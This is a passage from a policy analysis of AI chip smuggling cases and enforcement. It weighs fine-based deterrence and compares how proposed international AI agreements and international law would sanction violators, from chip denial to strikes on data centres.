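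Public accounts don't explain what first alerted investigators. The Bureau of Industry and Security had put shipments to the buyer on hold long before the indictment. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment alleges that Sun lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the servers in December 2025, when they were already in China.

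US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed a problem sooner, because OBON did not have the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space that so many servers would need. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a "red flag". Start-ups do order equipment before their buildings are ready, but a supplier could at least ask where the servers will go and check with the power company, which would be much cheaper than sending an inspector.

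**Megaspeed**, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI based its entry of 111,000 H100 equivalents on the difference of about 50,000 chips. The Commerce Department's monitoring systems had flagged suspicious activity in 2024. According to MeriTalk, the department requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities the following month. Nvidia then put the company on its no-sell list, and the Justice Department took over a criminal investigation.

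As of late November 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company in California, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), quotes an FBI official who alleges that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* reports that his company allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian firms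 in ten months of 2024. The evidence includes an email to a Malaysian government official that allegedly confirmed that 27 of the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Lui has not been convicted.

The first conviction for diverting AI chips came in a much smaller case. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty after buying or trying to buy $160.8 million worth of H100s and H200s. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that about $50 million worth reached China and law enforcement stopped the rest. Commerce Department agents intercepted one shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025.

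Taiwanese prosecutors indicted eight people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, though Nvidia says it found no sign that its staff knew of the diversion. UDN's *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪*, a Taiwanese news article, reports that 74 of the servers had left before customs officers demanded an export permit for the remaining 56. The permit application contained false information, and the scheme failed. One defendant denied the charges at a hearing in November, and another is on the run.

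Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. In November 2026 its home affairs ministry complained that Supermicro had given it only limited cooperation. The company disputes this (Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

In most of these cases, the authorities caught the alleged smugglers only after a large share of the hardware had already been shipped. The exceptions involved shipments that needed a permit or passed through a port where agents were already looking.

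### Would a fourfold fine deter a trader?

David Peters, who leads export enforcement at the Bureau, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that smuggling was happening and that higher penalties were "really key". He suggested that fines could start at four times the value of the unlawful transaction, or even "dramatically higher", according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. The current civil maximum for large deals is twice the transaction's value.

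A simple model shows when this increase would matter. A trader who cares only about money is deterred if

p × c × F > (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance of detection, c is the chance that the government collects the penalty, F is the penalty and G is the profit. The left side is the penalty the trader should expect on average. The right side is the expected profit, on the assumption that a trader who is caught makes none.

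Suppose a trader buys $100 million of chips and sells them at a 50% markup, for a profit (G) of $50 million. A fine of twice the chips' purchase value would be $200 million, and a fine of four times that value would be $400 million.

| Chance of detection | Fine | Expected profit | Expected penalty if c = 1 | Expected penalty if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 million | $45 million | $20 million | $6 million |
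| 10% | $400 million | $45 million | $40 million | $12 million |
| 25% | $200 million | $37.5 million | **$50 million** | $15 million |
| 25% | $400 million | $37.5 million | **$100 million** | $30 million |

Only the figures in bold exceed the expected profit. Doubling the fine doesn't change the outcome in any of the four pairs. If the chance of detection is 25% and the government always collects, the present maximum is already enough to deter the trader. If the chance is 10%, even the fourfold fine falls slightly short. If the government collects only 30% of the time, neither fine deters the trader at either detection rate.

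The fine needed to break even varies enormously:

| | c = 1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 10% | 4.5 times the value | 15 times the value |
| p = 25% | 1.5 times the value | 5 times the value |

A fourfold fine would therefore make a difference only in some intermediate cases, such as if the chance of detection were 15% and the government always collected the fine.

These numbers may overstate the fine's deterrent effect, because they assume a 50% markup, which is at the low end. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, and in one reported deal chips that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million. With a 100% markup, every multiple in the table doubles. The markup also tends to rise when governments tighten the rules. After the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Chinese buyers lost a legal alternative, and the Financial Times reported that more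 than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally over the next few months.

The assumption that a detected trader loses the profit is also optimistic. Lui's alleged sales took place in 2023 and 2024, about two years before his arrest, which is enough time to move a lot of money. If traders keep their profit even when caught, the right side of the formula becomes the full $50 million, and the expected loss from a twofold fine at 25% detection only equals the profit.

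### Who can pay?

The chance of collecting a fine probably deserves more attention than its size. A prosecutor described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025)). A $400 million fine on such a company is worth no more than a $40 million one, because the government can't collect either. Raising the fine can even lower the chance of collection, since fewer offenders can pay a larger amount.

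The people behind a company may be out of reach too. The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* reports that Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom prosecutors have not charged, now lives in Beijing.

Larger fines would have more effect on server makers, distributors and cloud companies, which have assets, need to keep buying chips, and can't easily disappear. For them c is close to 1, and a fourfold fine would justify spending much more on checking customers. Smugglers usually have to buy from such companies, so these checks could reduce smuggling even if the fines didn't deter smugglers directly. But Peters warned that heavy penalties might discourage companies from reporting their own violations. A company that discovers an illegal sale may not report it if doing so means a fine of four times the sale's value.

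The formula leaves out prison, which is probably the strongest deterrent for an individual whom the police can reach. A possible 20-year sentence can deter even someone with no money to lose. The formula also leaves out the loss of confiscated chips, which could exceed the profit, but the trader won't necessarily bear that loss. Hsu financed his purchases with more than $50 million in transfers from companies and individuals with links to China, so other people had put up much of the money at risk.

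Better detection helps in all these cases. With a fourfold fine and a 50% markup, the trader is deterred once the chance of detection passes 11% if the government always collects the fine, or 29% if it collects 30% of the time. CNAS proposes rewarding whistleblowers, modelled on a US securities programme that pays them 10 to 30% of the penalty. This could work well against established companies, whose employees know a lot and whose fines can be collected. It would work less well against shell companies, because whistleblowers would receive nothing if the fine went unpaid.

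### Why the detection rate is uncertain

Epoch AI's 25% is too high to use as p when estimating deterrence. It is the share of smuggled computing power that has been detected, so one huge case can raise it even if hundreds of small traders escape. It also includes smuggling that journalists uncovered, whether or not any authority acted. A trader who appears in a newspaper under a pseudonym counts as detected but may never pay a penalty.

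The risk of getting caught may also be higher, because Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed, even though a trader whose shipment is stopped at an airport has been caught. The risk also accumulates with each shipment. If each one has a 5% chance of exposure, a trader who makes ten has about a 40% chance of getting caught at some point, and investigators can then trace the earlier ones.

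More fundamentally, nobody has measured the 25%. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which it considers closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. That seems reasonable, but it isn't direct evidence about chip smuggling. In any case, traders act on the risk they perceive, and anyone who saw dealers openly advertising restricted chips in 2024 might reasonably have guessed that the risk of being caught was well below 25%.

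### Why fines hardly affect a state-backed buyer

All of this concerns the trader. The buyer in China usually faces no fine, because selling restricted chips is not illegal there and US authorities can't collect from a Chinese laboratory with no foreign assets. So c is close to zero for this buyer, and no realistic F makes up for that.

Fines can still affect the buyer indirectly by raising the price that traders demand. In the example above, with a fourfold fine, 25% detection and certain collection, smuggling is worthwhile only at a markup of about 133% or more. The buyer would then pay $233 million for chips worth $100 million. That would deter many start-ups, but a government that considers the chips vital to its military or AI industry might well pay. If enforcers collect the fine only 30% of the time, the necessary markup falls to 40%, which is less than buyers already pay.

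The Huawei case suggests that legal penalties can work slowly against a company its home state favours. The United States charged Huawei in early 2019, and a jury convicted it in November 2026 of conspiring to steal trade secrets and defrauding banks. Sentencing is due in September 2027, and Huawei plans to appeal. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026), the company could owe billions of dollars, but US restrictions have not stopped its worldwide growth. The case did not concern AI chips, and Huawei has yet to pay, so it is better evidence of delay than of the effect of a large fine.

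The number of chips that arrive is what matters to a state-backed buyer. Agents kept roughly $100 million of Hsu's chips out of China by stopping the shipments, and this doesn't depend on the penalty he eventually receives. Taiwanese customs officers did the same with 56 servers. Refusing further sales to a suspicious customer also keeps chips out, provided the refusal covers its subsidiaries. Suppliers can even withhold service after delivery. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, though it is unclear how easily other engineers could repair them.

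Denial has to come early, however, because no foreign authority can seize chips that are already running in a Chinese data centre.

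## What do proposed international AI agreements say should happen to violators?

Fines on traders barely affect a state-backed buyer, so several researchers have proposed agreements that would hold states responsible for the AI chips on their territory. The proposed consequences range from losing a trade certificate to having a data centre bombed. Most of the proposals describe inspections in detail but penalties only briefly. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the conversation about enforcing an AI treaty vital but "only just emerging".

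### Cutting states out of trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies, as meeting international standards for AI oversight. A state would fail certification if its rules were too lax or it didn't enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from that state, and could also stop selling it AI chips.

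*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says that both bans could be conditions of certification. If one state lost its certificate and a certified neighbour kept selling it chips, the neighbour would also be failing a standard and could lose its own certificate. This would have the same effect as a secondary sanction, except that the neighbour accepted the rule when it joined.

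The proposal borrows from bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering. Its main advantage is that a few major economies could start without a global consensus. Other states would join because they wanted the trade.

The import ban looks hard to apply. Customs officers can recognise a server, but they can't tell whether a factory used AI to design a shoe. As companies use AI in more of their work, the ban would come close to a ban on all trade, which few governments would impose on a large economy. The chip ban is much narrower and therefore more credible. A bigger gap is that the proposal leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, on the expectation that it will need a different approach, so a government could run the project its rivals fear most and still keep its certificate.

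*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes restricting chip sales as the only penalty. An International AI Agency would check how each state regulates frontier AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would not sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement copies a rule in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose parties may not export nuclear material to states that lack international safeguards.

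Under this penalty, neither states that never joined nor states that cheated can buy the chips, and a buyer must show that it qualifies. Participating states could resume sales once a state complied, so the agreement gives the state a way to end the penalty, which coercion requires. Belfield also wants to prevent "compute havens", states that attract AI developers by regulating them less, much as tax havens attract money.

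The argument that this would work depends on the supply chain. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state could not protect itself for long by stockpiling them.

Belfield warns that denying states chips encourages smuggling, algorithms that need fewer chips, and rival supply chains. States such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might also resent a system that allows some countries a technology and denies it to others, as many states resent the NPT. Belfield answered in 2024 that smuggling was small and that a Chinese supply chain was years if not decades from independence. Both points now look weaker. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the end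 of 2025, and Huawei already supplied about 6% of the world's AI chips that year.

Another objection is that the agreement would antagonise China. Belfield replies that it would at least give China a way to regain access by accepting verified safeguards. But Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies but not China, so China, which has the most reason to evade the rules, would probably not help to write them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still cites the idea as a direct proposal for a treaty backed by international inspectors.

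### Penalties for firms

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt training runs above an agreed size. It attaches penalties to each control, and nearly all of the penalties would fall on companies.

| Breach | Proposed consequences |
|---|---|
| Hiding transfers of chipmaking tools or components | No further access to those goods, export controls on the firm, coordinated international sanctions |
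| Misreporting chip production | Loss of export privileges, exclusion from markets, substantial fines |
| Renting out computing power without checking customers | Fines at first, then access bans or prosecution |
| Making more chips than a quota allows | Loss of the production licence, fines, loss of chipmaking inputs, exclusion from public contracts |
| Breaking export rules | Large fines, loss of export privileges, no more design software or firmware updates |

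The paper doesn't specify how large the fines should be. Its only example of a fine's size is the $1.3 billion penalty that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly.

Loss of suppliers is probably the strongest penalty in the table. A chip factory needs a constant flow of parts, software and maintenance, and the coalition could withhold these without having to locate the firm's money. The penalty would be less effective against a shell company that buys one batch of servers and disappears, because it doesn't need continuing supplies.

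Besides sanctions for hidden transfers, the paper suggests that governments "could impose sanctions for unauthorized chip acquisition or facility use", coordinated through multilateral agreements. It doesn't specify what these sanctions would be or who would impose them on whom.

Al Ramiah and colleagues rely more on the hardware. Under "offline licensing", a chip would perform a fixed number of operations and then stop or slow down until its owner obtained a new licence. An international body could refuse to renew the licence of a chip found in a prohibited country. This could disable chips even inside a data centre that foreign officers cannot enter.

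The technology isn't ready, though. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that a firmware version could be available within a year but that a well-resourced actor might break it, while tamper-resistant hardware would take longer. Owners with something to hide can also decline to install the new firmware on chips already in use. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes they take as models have struggled to enforce their rules against powerful or uncooperative states.

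### Limits on training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that parties prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP. Each party would report suspected developers of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council and prepare plans to halt a training run quickly.

The draft treaty is vague about enforcement. Parties promise "appropriate measures", agree to negotiate later over an enforcement agency, and settle disputes through talks. The draft sets no penalties and doesn't restrict trade with non-parties. A report to the Security Council might achieve little, because the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, can both veto the Council's decisions. The text was meant as a template, and Miotti's co-drafter, who posted it online as *an international treaty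 to implement a global compute cap*, asked for follow-up work to strengthen it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has by far the most detailed enforcement articles. Its writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence (AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks) with anything like current methods. The agreement would start with the United States and China and then add other countries.

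| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Holding a cluster of more than 16 H100e | Register it and place it in a monitored facility within 120 days |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in advance |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |
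| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Banned, with the same exceptions |

The limit of 16 H100e follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical peak perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. They would reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of an unregistered cluster of that size could hardly use it to commit the main offence. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

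These limits are far stricter than current American law. A Chinese company can rent up to about 760 H100s abroad before its supplier needs a US licence. At the same rate, those chips would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days.

The limits are also lower than the amount of computation companies already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. To keep up, the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately change the limits for 30 days without waiting for the governing council's approval, so a training run could become illegal partway through.

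Non-parties would face something close to an embargo. Under the agreement, parties would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them. Parties would also need authorisation to sell them other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced processes, a category that includes many ordinary processors. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in a party's data centre, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could stop this too. They describe the freedom to own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join, though it mainly means that members would not be attacked for having a data centre.

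### From complaint to use of force

The agreement sets out a sequence of responses to a suspected violation, with short deadlines at the beginning:

1. A party raises its concern with the accused party, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the complaining party, it can ask an Executive Council to settle the matter. The council can order an inspection, and the accused must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
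3. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions".
4. Protective actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They can target parties and non-parties alike.

Except in emergencies, protective actions can be taken only after milder measures, such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Much of the complaints procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

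Sanctions are therefore a step towards the use of force. The articles don't specify which goods they would cover, how long they would last, or what the target would have to do to end them. The rules for protective actions are much more detailed. A state that attacks a data centre must announce its target and its conditions for stopping, and limit harm to civilians. It may not annex territory, and it must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is over.

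Under the draft agreement, a state that withdrew could still face protective actions afterwards. It would give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or destroy its registered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and that sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues also mention three stronger options that their draft leaves out: switches that let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, hardware locks that stop new chips from working unless several parties approve, and placing important facilities in third countries that could confiscate them.

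### Who decides, and on what evidence?

| Proposal | Who would decide | What would trigger a response |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The certifying organisation | Lax AI rules, or failure to enforce them |
| Belfield | The agency assesses, and participating states withhold chips | No finding that the state complies |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Mostly national regulators, with help from an international body | Gaps in registers, audits or customs records |
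| Miotti | Each party reports, and the Security Council may act | Suspicion of highly dangerous AI development |
| Scher and colleagues | The council for joint measures, any party for protective actions | "Credible evidence" of prohibited activity |

Trade-based proposals can use a low standard of proof, because refusing to sell someone chips does limited damage if the suspicion is wrong. A mistaken airstrike would do more damage, and "credible evidence" is a vague standard for launching one.

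Under the agreement, if a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the other parties will also presume that it was trying to create superintelligence. This makes guilt easier to establish, because a violator could otherwise claim to be building something harmless, such as a weather model, and investigators would struggle to disprove it. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that compliance is hard to verify when benign and dangerous AI work look alike. But the presumption would treat a careless company and a secret state project as having the same aim. The careless company's host country would be protected mainly by the requirement that any protective action be necessary and proportionate.

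Violations by the powers that run the agreement are harder to deal with. The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. If American intelligence found an undeclared Chinese data centre, China could block an inspection, because inspections need the council's approval. On a natural reading of the rules, China could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, and with it any call for sanctions, since neither the article on the council nor the one on disputes bars a member from voting on its own conduct. The United States could block action against itself in the same way.

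Any party may still impose its own sanctions or take protective actions on its own judgment, and the council reviews protective actions only afterwards. The United States would have a veto in the review of its own protective actions. The other parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" protective actions, but a nuclear-armed state that denied the accusation is unlikely to see an attack on its territory as measured. The joint penalties could therefore work against Brazil or France, but the United States and China would rely on threatening each other.

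Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects geopolitical reality, and they are probably right that neither country would join a body that could outvote it. But it also means that the agreement's collective sanctions can't be used against the two countries that could most easily break it.

The other proposals have the same problem. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the allies could in theory punish the United States, since American companies depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. But Belfield lists East Asian allies' reliance on American protection against China as one obstacle to the allies building frontier AI without the United States. That reliance would also make them very reluctant to withhold chips from American companies.

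An Opinio Juris post suggests studying the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals instead of states, but doesn't present the court as best practice. Prosecuting the officials or executives who ordered a forbidden training run would avoid punishing the rest of the population, but someone would still have to arrest them.

### Sabotage instead of sanctions

An agreement on sanctions may matter little if great powers already restrain each other mainly through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superpowers already deter each other through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side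 dares to attack first. The strategy relies on sabotage to restrain great powers and on withholding dangerous AI capabilities to deal with rogue actors.

The speed of large runs is a good argument for this view. A site with 10,000 H100s running at half their theoretical peak would complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 28 hours, when the accused state would still have most of its five days to answer the complaint. A site with 760,000 H100e, the largest in May 2026, could finish a run a thousand times larger in about 15 days. Sanctions might discourage a government from starting such a run or slow down its next one, but they would rarely stop one in progress, whereas sabotage could do so without a vote.

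*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that threats of sabotage may be the default outcome. States could escalate from cyberattacks through "model poisoning" (corrupting a rival's AI system) to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Alternatively, fear of sabotage might lead governments to restrain their own developers, so that nobody attacks. The paper says this deterrence works if the consequences are "hopefully large enough".

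Scher and colleagues accept the threat of sabotage but want rules for it. They argue that deterrence is stronger when everyone knows in advance what will provoke an attack, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. Their precedents are Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

This point about clarity is also the best argument against relying on sabotage alone. Without an agreed limit, each government has to guess which of its rival's projects are bids for dominance and how advanced they are. A wrong guess could start a war over an ordinary commercial data centre. With a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, both sides would at least know how much computation is allowed, though they would still need inspectors to find out whether anyone had exceeded it.

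Inspection and sabotage are hard to combine, however. The agreement requires states to gather their chips in declared facilities and report the locations, and Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that such chips are easier to disable. But a government that expects an attack would rather scatter its chips or put them underground, and it would see a register of sites as a list of targets.

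Threats of sabotage are also believable only when the violation is serious enough to justify risking war. No government is likely to bomb a neutral country because a trader there shipped 50 servers to a forbidden buyer, or because a cloud company rented 1,000 chips to the wrong customer. But many such deals together could supply a frontier project, so a coalition would need penalties it would be willing to use against these smaller offences.

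## On what legal basis could governments impose sanctions together?

Governments can impose some penalties for these smaller offences without any special legal basis. As Franchini (2023) explains in *Extraterritorial sanctions in response to global security challenges*, international law lets a state act in unfriendly ways, such as withdrawing voluntary aid, at any time and for any reason. Lawyers call such acts retorsion. Refusing to sell AI chips to a country is retorsion if the government has never promised to let that country buy them.

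Governments could impose sanctions together by each acting under its own national law and coordinating with the others. They need a firmer basis if they want to do something they have promised not to do, such as restricting trade with a fellow member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), or to oblige other countries to join in. That basis could come from the UN Security Council, a treaty's compliance clause, or the law of countermeasures.

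### The Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order all UN members to impose trade bans or asset freezes if it decides that a situation threatens international peace, even if nobody has broken a treaty. The Council's orders override states' other treaty obligations, so a resolution would remove most of the legal problems described below.

A 2022 UN Security Council resolution on Haiti requires every state to stop arms from reaching listed people "from or through their territories or by their nationals". A similar resolution on AI chips would oblige Malaysia and Singapore to police their ports and companies, whatever they thought of American export rules. Governments often go further than the Council requires. Franchini cites a study that found states had added their own measures to 90% of the UN sanctions it examined.

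The main obstacle to sanctions through the UN Security Council is the veto. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it. A member that is party to a dispute has to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can therefore veto sanctions against themselves, their companies and friendly states.

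The United States currently objects to almost any UN role in governing AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for a UN scientific panel on AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. AP (2026) quoted a US official as saying that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". At a Security Council session in September, China called for limits on AI, according to CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site. But China considers American chip controls illegitimate and is very unlikely to vote to enforce them.

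The Council might agree to act on a danger that both countries fear, such as terrorists getting hold of large numbers of chips. Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a precedent. It requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. A similar resolution on chips could reach smugglers and negligent host states, but not the countries with the most chips.

A veto can also weaken sanctions after the Council has adopted them. In September 2026 Russia and China blocked a one-year extension for the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran, although 11 members voted in favour, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Both countries deny that these sanctions are still in force, because they reject the "snapback" that restored them. A Russian veto in 2024 ended 14 years of expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. Any monitoring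 body for AI chips would be safer with a permanent mandate, because the Council would need a new resolution to close it.

### A treaty's own compliance clause

The parties to a treaty can agree in advance what will happen to violators. An obvious model is Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, which provides for four responses:

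1. **Request and deadline.** The Executive Council, a committee of member states, asks the state to correct the problem by a certain date.
2. **Loss of privileges.** If the state misses the deadline, the Conference of all parties can restrict or suspend its rights under the convention until it complies.
3. **Collective measures.** If a banned activity could seriously damage the purpose of the convention, the Conference can recommend joint action "in conformity with international law".
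4. **Referral.** In particularly grave cases, the Conference must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The harshest responses have the weakest legal force. Parties can ignore a recommendation, and the reference to international law suggests that they need another legal basis for any measure that would normally be illegal. If a case is referred to the UN Security Council, a permanent member can veto action. The parties fully control only the loss of privileges, which is mild under this convention. When the Conference used it against Syria in 2021, Syria lost its vote and its right to hold office in the organisation.

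An AI treaty could make membership valuable by giving members the right to buy advanced chips. Suspending that right would cut off a violator's supply without a Security Council vote. The violator would also find it hard to call the suspension illegal, because it had accepted the rule allowing it when it joined.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar procedure. Its inspectors report a suspected violation to the director general, who passes the report to a Board of Governors from 35 countries. If the Board finds a violation, it calls on the state to correct it and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still fails to act within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment the agency supplied. It can also recommend that the state's membership privileges be suspended,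 which requires a two-thirds majority in the General Conference of all members.

The Board can find a violation by majority vote, and no country has a veto. This is an advantage over the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which the United States or China could block a finding against itself. But the agency can't impose trade sanctions. After a referral, the Security Council or individual governments decide whether to impose them.

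Courts are unlikely to fill the gap. Dunworth's *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (2019) notes that disputes under the chemical weapons treaty can go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree, and no party has used this option. The Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Of the nine, only Britain had both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the court's jurisdiction, but the case against it also failed.

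A compliance clause also binds only the states that join the treaty. A government that expects to break the rules can stay out, or withdraw if the treaty allows it.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal but that international law permits in response to another state's wrongdoing. Suppose a party to an AI treaty hides a data centre. Another party could suspend its obligations under a trade agreement until inspectors get access to the site. The suspended obligation doesn't have to be related to the breached one, which matters because the most direct response, exceeding the AI treaty's limits too, would defeat the treaty's purpose.

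The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. Jackson and Paddeu (2024), in *The Countermeasures of Others*, summarise the main conditions:

- The target must have broken an obligation first, and the aim must be to make it comply.
- The measure must be temporary, reversible and proportionate.
- The sender must first call on the target to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can act faster in urgent cases. Some states dispute the duty to give notice and negotiate.
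- The measure may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

Proportionality depends on the injury and on how serious the violation was. Stopping chip deliveries to a state that hides 10,000 chips would probably be proportionate, but freezing all of a government's foreign reserves because a company there failed to declare 50 servers almost certainly would not be.

These conditions suit sanctions meant to coerce, but not a coalition's effort to hold a rival back indefinitely, because the measure has to end once the target complies. They also can't justify the airstrikes on data centres that Scher and colleagues would permit as a last resort. A strike on a non-party, which never agreed to the treaty's procedures, would need some other justification, such as self-defence.

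The right to take countermeasures belongs to "injured" states. If a country breaks a promise it made only to the United States, for example to screen the customers of its data centres, only the United States is injured. But under some treaties, a violation by one party radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example. A treaty limiting training runs would probably qualify too, since each party would hold back only because the others did. Every party could then respond to a violation as an injured state.

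Lawyers disagree about whether states that are not injured may join in sanctions when the obligation violated is owed to a group of states or to the entire world. When governments discussed this at the UN in 2000 and 2001, six spoke in favour, 13 against, and ten urged caution. The International Law Commission left the question open.

Groups of states have since imposed sanctions on Zimbabwe, Syria, Myanmar, Russia and others, which some scholars regard as proof that the law now permits countermeasures of this kind. Jackson and Paddeu are more doubtful, because most of the participants were Western and they rarely described their sanctions as countermeasures. Some of the sanctions may also have been legal on other grounds, in which case they are not evidence of a new rule. Estonia, Ireland, Italy, Poland and Costa Rica have endorsed the right to join in such countermeasures, while China,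 France and Canada have rejected it. Jackson and Paddeu conclude that the law "remains uncertain".

They also find no legal basis for a state to take countermeasures purely on another's behalf. If the Netherlands was not itself injured, an American request would not entitle it to break a treaty obligation. The Netherlands could still stop ASML from servicing chipmaking machines in the violator's factories if it had no obligation to allow the service.

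A treaty could settle much of this among its parties by giving each the right to respond to any violation. It could also provide for independent findings on violations because, as Dunworth points out, countermeasures are politically difficult without credible confirmation that a violation took place.

A country that never accepted a limit on training runs breaks no obligation by exceeding it, however dangerous the run may be. Countermeasures are lawful only in response to a wrongful act, so the coalition could not use them against that country. It could still refuse to sell the country chips, as long as this didn't break the coalition's own commitments. Countermeasures could be justified if the country had violated some other rule, for example if its intelligence service had stolen the chips from a warehouse abroad.

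### Parallel national measures

Western governments sanctioned Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 without an order from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Each government used its own laws and coordinated with the others. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan, for example, drew up a common list of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, and each applies its own export controls to them.

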